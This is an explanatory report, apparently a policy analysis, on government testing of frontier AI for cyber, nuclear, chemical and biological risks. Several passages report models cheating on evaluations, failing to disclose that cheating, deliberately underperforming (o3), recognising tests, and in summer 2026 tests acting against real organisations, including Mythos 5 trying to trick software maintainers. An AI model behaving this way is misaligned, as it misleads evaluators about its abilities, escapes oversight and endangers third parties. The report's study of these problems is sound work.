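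Adding tasks narrows the interval slowly. With 310 successes in 500 tasks, it would still run from about 58% to 66%. To distinguish 62% from 60% with confidence, the agency would need more than 2,000 tasks, and experts take a long time to build realistic hacking tasks. An agency with 50 tasks therefore needs to decide how it will treat unclear results before it sees any. It could treat a model as dangerous unless the whole interval lies below 60%, or as safe unless the whole interval lies above 60%. The model with 31 successes would count as dangerous under the first rule and safe under the second. The agency cannot choose between the rules on statistical grounds, because the choice depends on whether it would rather restrict a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

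The right margin of error also depends on what the agency wants to know. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the much larger set of similar questions that the benchmark represents. Running the same 50 tasks repeatedly gives a very precise result for those 50, but it is much less informative about the wider set, because the result still depends on which tasks the agency happened to pick. Using data from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST found that some pairs of models differed clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. Security agencies nearly always care about the wider set, since no attacker will face the exact tasks in the test.

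Tests can also become too easy. If a model solves almost every task, evaluators learn little more than that it is at least as good as the hardest task requires. The longest task in one AISI set would take a person 12 hours, and two models from spring 2026 did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could not set a useful upper limit on their ability. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI's caution that "no single benchmark result should be read as a precise measure" of capability.

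None of this explains why the threshold should be 60% and not 40%. A good reason would link scores to harm, for instance by showing that models above 60% make successful attacks much more common, but nobody has established such a link. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the available cyber measures do not share a scale or estimate the probability of a real incident. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, notes that the field lacks agreed methods for evaluating even cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. For now, officials set thresholds by judging how much ability is too much.

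### Does success in a simulation predict harm outside it?

Kirgis and colleagues distinguish between a test's internal validity, meaning that high scorers have the ability in question, and its external validity, meaning that this ability carries over to real conditions. A test on a simulated network can have high internal validity but low external validity.

The most obvious difference is that real networks have defenders. In many simulations nobody is watching, so a model can make a thousand conspicuous attempts to log in. In a well-run company, the first few dozen might lead someone to block the account. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment that tests the effect of defenders. The researchers first checked that their AI attacker could handle undefended practice networks, one of which had 15 machines. They then ran attacks on other networks with and without AI defenders.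 Because the network stays the same, a change in the attacker's success can be attributed to the defence. An undefended simulation can still be a fair test, since many small utilities and hospitals have nobody watching their networks overnight.

Simulations also leave out steps that a real attack can require, such as choosing a target, setting up servers that investigators cannot trace, and collecting a ransom. A high score may therefore overstate what a model could do alone. A low score can understate the risk, because attackers can work with the model. A model that completes only 28 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack could still help a competent criminal who can do the other four. Evaluators therefore learn more by recording which steps the model completed than by recording only a pass or fail.

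In ordinary software work, test scores can greatly overstate how usable a model's code is. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software project maintainers would reject half of the AI-written solutions that pass a popular coding benchmark's automatic checks. Hacking may be more forgiving, because an attacker's code can be ugly and only has to work once.

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman at CAISI, lists as an open question how well tests before release predict risks afterwards. Governments could begin to answer it by recording their predictions and comparing them with later incidents. They could also commission authorised attacks on real systems and check whether the models that do best in simulations also do best there. Until someone does this on a large scale, simulation scores are more useful for ranking models than for forecasting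 damage.

### Leaked answers, shortcuts and models that recognise a test

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and published solutions. A model trained on the answers can repeat them without being able to solve similar problems, which raises its score without improving its ability. The error is worst when evaluators compare two models and only one was trained on the test.

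A model with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the records of CAISI's past evaluations and found models doing this on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. They solved the task this way in at least 0.3% of the runs. On an internal CAISI benchmark, models succeeded through a different kind of cheating in 4.8% of the runs. They flooded the server until it crashed instead of exploiting a particular software flaw as intended, and the automatic grader counted that as a success.

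Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to break the rules of its cyber tests. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one case, a setup error by AISI had made a task impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alarm. The attempt would not have counted toward the score, but it is quite good evidence of what the model will try.

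The main remedy is to read the logs, the full record of what the model did. AISI reviews them by hand for all the capability results it publishes and uses another AI model to search for suspicious behaviour. Asking the model whether it cheated does not work well, because models have often failed to mention cheating or described it as allowed. Reviewers can also find errors in the logs that make a model look weaker than it is. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug that led the research organisation METR to underestimate one of Anthropic's models by 16%. AISI and CAISI worked together on a method for such reviews, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), which includes checking whether the test worked as intended before interpreting its results.

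A model may act more carefully than usual, or do worse on purpose, when something in the task suggests a test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should give wrong answers because a strong result would bring a penalty. Evaluators can remove obvious clues, make tasks look more like ordinary work, and search the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test. NAAIMES asks them to report any such signs with the results but warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. For a dangerous-capability test, this matters most when the score is low, because a model can fail on purpose but cannot easily fake a successful break-in.

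### What secrecy gains and loses

Keeping a test secret is the simplest protection against leaked answers. If developers have never seen the questions, they cannot train a model on them, either by accident or to raise its score. AISI and Irregular keep private sets of cyber tasks partly for this reason.

A classified benchmark can include secret knowledge of real threats. Government experts may know of undisclosed software flaws, the methods of foreign hackers, or the particular mistake that ruins most attempts at a weapon. They can then test whether a model can provide the information an attacker needs, whereas an outside evaluator has to guess what that is. Publishing such questions would help attackers. The ability to use them in secret is the strongest technical argument for classified tests, including the one behind the secret cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409.

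Khan points out that using classified knowledge to evaluate models requires security clearances, data-sharing arrangements and interagency cooperation that do not yet exist in usable form. If evaluators send classified questions to a model on the developer's ordinary servers, they also expose those questions to the developer's systems. To prevent this, the agency needs the model in a secure facility, either at the developer or elsewhere.

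When a test is secret, outsiders cannot check it for mistakes. Tests by competent organisations have included graders that reward a crashed server, tasks that are impossible to solve and budgets that stop a model too early. A classified test is no less likely to have such flaws, and fewer people are able to find them. A developer whose model crosses a secret threshold may be unable to tell whether the model is dangerous, the grader is faulty or the agency has moved the threshold. Researchers cannot repeat the test, and Congress and the public have to take the result on trust.

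In July 2026, NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a closed testing environment that keeps its questions secret (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations contribute unpublished data, and developers submit models. Participation is voluntary. NIST plans to publish each model's name, task, score and margin of uncertainty on a public leaderboard.

NIST's AITE platform does not test for dangerous capabilities. According to *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and it started with results from a single model. NIST hopes to expand the platform in four phases to hundreds of tests and to make it secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government data. NIST has set no dates for the later phases.

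Agencies with classified tests could borrow part of this approach. They could publish the number of tasks, the token budget, the number of attempts and the margin of error without revealing any questions. Reviewers with clearances but no role in building the test could read the logs. Agencies could also run a public benchmark alongside the secret one and report whether the two rank models in the same order. If the rankings differ, either the secret test measures something the public one misses or one of them is flawed, and the reviewers could investigate the discrepancy.

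## What have government tests found about AI and hacking?

Until April 2025, no AI model could complete the expert-level hacking tasks that AISI, the British testing institute, uses. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-secured simulated company network in every attempt, without human help. But nobody was defending that network, so the test doesn't show how well models would do against people who watch for intruders and respond.

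The American and British institutes ran their first joint tests in late 2024, examining Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Hacking was one of the subjects they tested. Models were still weak at hacking then. In spring 2024, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

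Most of the detailed public figures since then come from AISI. CAISI has published detailed evaluations of Chinese models, but its May 2026 announcement included no results for the unreleased models it had tested.

### The first complete attack on a simulated network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from most customers, on April 7, 2026. AISI tested the model on capture-the-flag tasks at four difficulty levels. For the two hardest levels, AISI averaged five runs per model, each with up to 50 million tokens. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tasks.

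AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which runs from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

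OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to the same result within a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the model finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts (AISI later said 3 of 10) and beat Mythos Preview on some capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's tests show that Mythos Preview was a large advance on earlier models, although Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics cited GPT-5.5's similar performance as a reason to think Anthropic had exaggerated. GPT-5.5's results better support a different criticism, that holding back one company's model gives defenders little extra time when a rival is only weeks behind.

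AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
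|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
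| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would come out at least this far ahead by luck nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

A small gain in reliability can also make a long attack much more likely to succeed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of steps would finish 30% of its attacks. At 98.4%, it would finish 60%. A government's test result for one version of a model before release may therefore be outdated a few weeks later, even if the model's name has not changed.

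AISI concluded from the April tests that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The simulations began with the model already inside an undefended network.

### How quickly models are improving

AISI also tracks how long a human would need to do the hacking tasks that models can complete. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, tasks become almost three times as long at the slower pace and almost six times as long at the faster one.

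Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI's set contains six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Under the same token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI reported that it could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

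The estimate of 4.7 months does not depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks, a related but broader field, imply a similar figure of 4.2 months.

AISI's human comparisons are weaker because it timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. There is good evidence that models are improving within months, but not enough to forecast precisely when they will reach a particular level. Longer tasks are also not necessarily more harmful.

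### Zero Energy, a network with no planted weakness

Once models could finish The Last Ones, AISI built harder tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations protect their computers. The hardest is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure.

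Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no planted route, and its security followed many recommended practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, found their own ways through. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not previously seen models do in its simulations.

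The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even a small criminal group could afford many attempts at these prices if it had an equally capable model without safeguards.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, shortly before its release, and published the results on December 1. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". The strongest models now solve it every time, so it can only compare them by time and cost. It can still separate them from weaker models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic's Mythos 5 nor the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest simulation.

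GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which suggests that its true success rate on this network is at least 78%. The result is much weaker evidence about other companies' networks, because the model attacked the same one each time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error also gave the model a head start. This probably shortened its times, and it may have made the attack easier to finish.

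### Does Zero Energy count as a hardened target?

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the level above the "High" rating it gave GPT-5.6 Sol. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers its own results consistent with the Critical rating for both Astra models.

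Zero Energy is better evidence for the second ability, because the models worked out whole attacks on a network with good security. But success against one simulated company cannot show that a model can break into many real critical systems.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a more cautious conclusion. The company judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy.

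Irregular's scores also suggest that GPT-6 Astra may still be weak at evading detection, where it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It improved more on individual network attack tasks, where it succeeded in 100% of attempts, up from 94%, and on finding and exploiting software flaws, where its score rose from 85% to 100%. Weakness at evading detection could matter a great deal against an alert defender, but a model could succeed in Zero Energy without being good at hiding because no security team was watching.

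### What safeguards change

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the attacks. Some of the figures on how well the safeguards work come only from the developer. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's safety report on the model, mentions both internal and external testing of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

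That is a large improvement, but it would not stop everyone. If ten such requests each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about three times in five. In addition to refusals, OpenAI monitors usage and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so a user who keeps trying may attract attention.

None of this protects against open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and its newest results suggest that the gap has broadly held. If the gap continues to hold, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra will become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027, and defenders can use the time before then to prepare.

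### Tests that reached real systems

In summer 2026, several models under test attacked computers unrelated to the tests. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported in July that an OpenAI system trained to look for security flaws had hacked another company on its own.

AISI discovered a case in its own laboratory on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. It stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainers of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but a maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but it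 acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The actions came from 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These numbers are not a reliable measure of how often either model misbehaves. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by Mythos 5, and some later runs used material that an earlier run had left online.

AISI had not asked the models to deceive anyone or attack outside systems. It had given them internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but had not told them what they were allowed to use it for. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the model to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. Faulty instructions do not fully explain the behavior, because models sometimes acted outside the test's limits even when they had the information they needed. AISI could not determine when the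 models understood that they were affecting the real world.

According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the OpenAI models it was testing that they had no internet access, but a configuration error connected them anyway. A made-up target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. The model appears to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise, so the case is evidence of poor containment more than of a model ignoring its limits.

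Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases across the four companies, the models used basic methods. A test can therefore cause damage even if the model has no exceptional hacking skill.

These incidents exposed a conflict between realism and safety, because the conditions that reveal a model's full ability also let it do harm if it gets out of the test environment. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October 1 it had tightened its internet access controls, added monitoring during tests, and revised its test designs, and it was ready to resume most of the paused tests.

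The new controls could make results harder to compare over time. If a model scores lower without open internet access, testers need to know whether it is less capable or just has fewer tools. A sealed facility, such as one for classified tests, would protect outsiders better, but testers would have to supply in advance whatever tools a real attacker could download.

After the incidents, OpenAI also announced a review of how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. Stricter conditions could prevent accidents, but governments would learn less about what the models can do if companies became much less willing to grant such requests.

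The risk persists in newer models. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried more often than earlier OpenAI models to tamper, without authorisation, with software that others rely on. Testers can't assume that more capable models will stay within instructions more reliably.

### From simulations to real attacks

The evidence is strongest for networks without active defenders. In 2026, models went from sometimes taking over a weak network to reliably taking over one with good security. A real attacker would also have to get into the network first, which The Last Ones and Cooling Tower did not test.

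There is much less evidence about networks with people and software that detect intruders. Defenders might block a model's access early in a 15-hour attack. But a model that can complete the attack in 5 hours leaves them less time to react, and criminals can run several copies at once. In April, AISI announced plans for simulations with monitoring and real-time responses, which could show whether defenders' ability to intervene matters more than the speed and number of attacking models.

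The clearest effect outside the laboratory so far has been on defence. Martin reported in September that software makers had released patches at record rates in the months after June 2026, but that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This could mean that safeguards and limited access were working, that criminals were slow to adopt the new models, or that some attacks went unnoticed. The report came before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, so it provides no evidence about how criminals might use that model.

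British officials expect attacks to increase. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it "highly likely" that AI will let hostile groups work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, although it probably will not change their basic goals. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. In response to the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* urges all organisations to reconsider their risks.

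Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues that attackers will benefit more at first because they can use AI more freely than defenders. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes a hospital's server, but the hospital cannot take that risk. If he is right, the record number of patches will help only organisations that can install them before an attacker uses the flaws.

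## How are nuclear, chemical and biological risks tested when the knowledge is secret?

If a company asks its model how to build a nuclear weapon, its staff may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. Government weapons scientists could tell, but explaining why the answer is dangerous might reveal a secret. Testers can partly get around this problem by having experts with security clearances question the model in a classified setting, having specialists write substitute questions based on public material, or having a company and an agency build a filter together without sharing everything they know.

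Secrecy causes the most trouble in tests of nuclear risk. In biology, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that an untrained person more often lacks skill than knowledge. A test of biological risk therefore has to cover what people can do in a laboratory as well as what the model can tell them.

### Cleared experts and stand-in questions

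An expert with a security clearance can compare the model's answer with the classified information and ask follow-up questions, so nobody has to write the secret down for the developer. But the developer may learn only that a problem exists, which makes it hard to fix.

Stand-in questions avoid secrets altogether. The best-known set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is useful for both weapons and ordinary science. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four models that anyone can download scored between 78% and 86% on the 1,273 biology questions and between 65% and 77% on the 408 chemistry questions. But because the questions must be safe to publish, they can test for the secret knowledge only indirectly.

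Many biology questions have also become too easy. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many tasks no longer reveal much about the models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter most for real risks. An average score can hide such gains. If a benchmark has 900 easy questions that every model gets right and 100 hard ones, a model that improves from 20 to 60 correct answers on the hard questions triples its score on them, but its overall score rises only from 92% to 96%.

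Developers also use these tests to compare a new model with existing ones. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection rated Beam's biological weapons risk "Limited" because it judged that Beam did not materially add to what existing open-weight models could do. That argument is reasonable for a single release, but each new open-weight model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no developer has to report.

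### The nuclear classifier

In April 2024, Anthropic and the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began to assess whether Anthropic's Claude models could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red-teamed the models in a secure environment for a year. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes another aim of the partnership, which was to find ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments. Anthropic's public account does not include the red team's findings on how much Claude knew about weapons.

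The partners then moved from testing the models to monitoring their users. The NNSA drew on the red-teaming to compile a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories.

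To check the classifier, the NNSA and Anthropic needed conversations that they already knew to be harmful or harmless. Because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones from them, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the cycle.

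In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

The classifier's only errors were weapons prompts that it missed. These made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the weapons prompts, so weapons prompts were about 73% of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2). If the set had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

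Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a very low false alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about 45% of the time. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts and no errors.

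The test had another weakness, which more prompts of the same kind would not fix. Both the classifier and the test prompts came from NNSA material, so a good score mainly shows that the classifier follows the NNSA's guidance. People in a real weapons programme might ask about things the guidance leaves out. The NNSA may even have had to omit some of the most telling indicators, because naming them would have revealed why they matter.

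### Many false alarms from a low error rate

Nearly three quarters of the prompts in Anthropic's test were about weapons. Such conversations are rare among real users, so a flag on a real conversation is much more likely to be a false alarm.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the classifier screens one million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. At a detection rate of 94.8%, it catches about 95 of the 100. The number of false flags depends on its error rate on the other 999,900 harmless conversations.

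| False alarm rate | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1% | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.6% | 95 | About 36,000 | 0.3% |

Even if the classifier correctly clears 99.9% of harmless conversations, more than nine in ten of the conversations it flags are harmless. Automatically banning everyone it flagged would mostly affect students, engineers and people following the news.

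A second check can make the flags much more reliable. In the first row of the table, suppose a reviewer clears 95% of the harmless conversations that were flagged and keeps all the dangerous ones. About 50 false flags remain alongside the 95 true ones, so roughly two in three flags are correct.

Anthropic's experience was similar. It first tested the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. Another Anthropic tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless because it had more context.

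The classifier also caught some deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because the red team was not writing prompts to suit the classifier. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in real use, but its account gives no detection or false alarm rate for real conversations. A detection rate would be hard to calculate because the company would have to know about the dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

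Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA.

### DualChem and questions with two uses

In chemistry, officials helped an outside company write a test. Scale AI, which builds evaluations for businesses and governments, signed a research agreement with NIST's centre in February 2025. FedScoop reported that Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and that the government chose chemistry. Government experts and the centre then advised on the test's scope and question types. This lets officials steer a test towards important subjects without explaining why they are important.

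Scale released the result, DualChem, on October 28, 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a set of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis, purification and the handling of information. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Each is realistic, and its answer could serve either legitimate research or a harmful project. Scale keeps the questions private.

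Scale ran more than 30 frontier models on the benchmark. According to Sehwag's announcement, the average model answered about 50% correctly and the best about 67%. Scale also gave some of the tasks to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. They scored around 32% without a model and around 48% with one.

The second comparison is more informative about risk than the first, because the gain of 16 percentage points shows that people who already have some training can use a model's knowledge. But the gain is only in answering questions, and those questions are ambiguous by design, so a right answer is not necessarily dangerous.

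DualChem also tests whether models identify a question's possible harmful uses. They often did, but gave a substantial answer anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. The models' ratings of how serious a scenario was matched experts' ratings only weakly.

This makes refusals a poor basis for safeguards in chemistry. A model trained to refuse every question with a possible harmful use would refuse all 600 questions in DualChem, including those a graduate student might ask about a failed experiment. The asker's intentions matter more than the wording, and a model rarely has good evidence of those intentions.

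### Biology on paper

Biology has the most public evidence, including government studies by UK AISI and the US Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory. Models do very well in written tests. For UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with PhDs or equivalent experience answered private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored 60% higher than the biologists, or about 61%.

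Models also help beginners write plans. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan of those who had only the internet. The 95% interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is almost certainly real. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as making success "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as probabilities. If 20 in 100 people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 20 to 80. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 54 successes in 100, or 2.7 times as many.

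Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), at Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, found a similar advantage on computer-based biology tasks. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

### Biology at the bench

The evidence from real laboratories is weaker and less consistent. At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, the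 reported totals were four of five with o1 and three of five without it, although the description of the individual attempts implies two of five without it. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

A much larger trial found hardly any benefit from using AI models in its main result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

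With only nine successes, the trial could not detect even a fairly large effect. The interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate. Other measures favoured the models. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. A combined analysis of all tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but that estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

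The low success rate could mean that the difficulty of learning hands-on skills from text protects the public. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models' bad advice was also a cause. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' chats and notebooks for one of the harder tasks, which required people to choose the right pieces of DNA and then assemble them.

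The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. By the new count, only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

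The 41% may be too high for the group as a whole, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. And 17 of the 29 still failed, so hands-on skill remains an obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back in 2025, and handle badly written questions better, so the trial probably understates the risk from current models.

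AISI's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, Transformer reported. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot tell whether its novices did better than those in the American trial because the models were better, the tasks were easier or the participants had more support. A new trial of the same tasks with current models would help settle the question.

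Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to stop an attacker.

These trials may also have studied the wrong people. Trained scientists already have the skills that the novices lacked, so the results may reveal little about how much a model would help them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The company described five cases, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026).

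Secrecy may also become a weaker safeguard if AI models can work out what developers withhold. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, partly to prevent misuse. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test, built with SecureBio, of whether a general-purpose model can rebuild such a tool from the published part.

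### Who tests for these risks now

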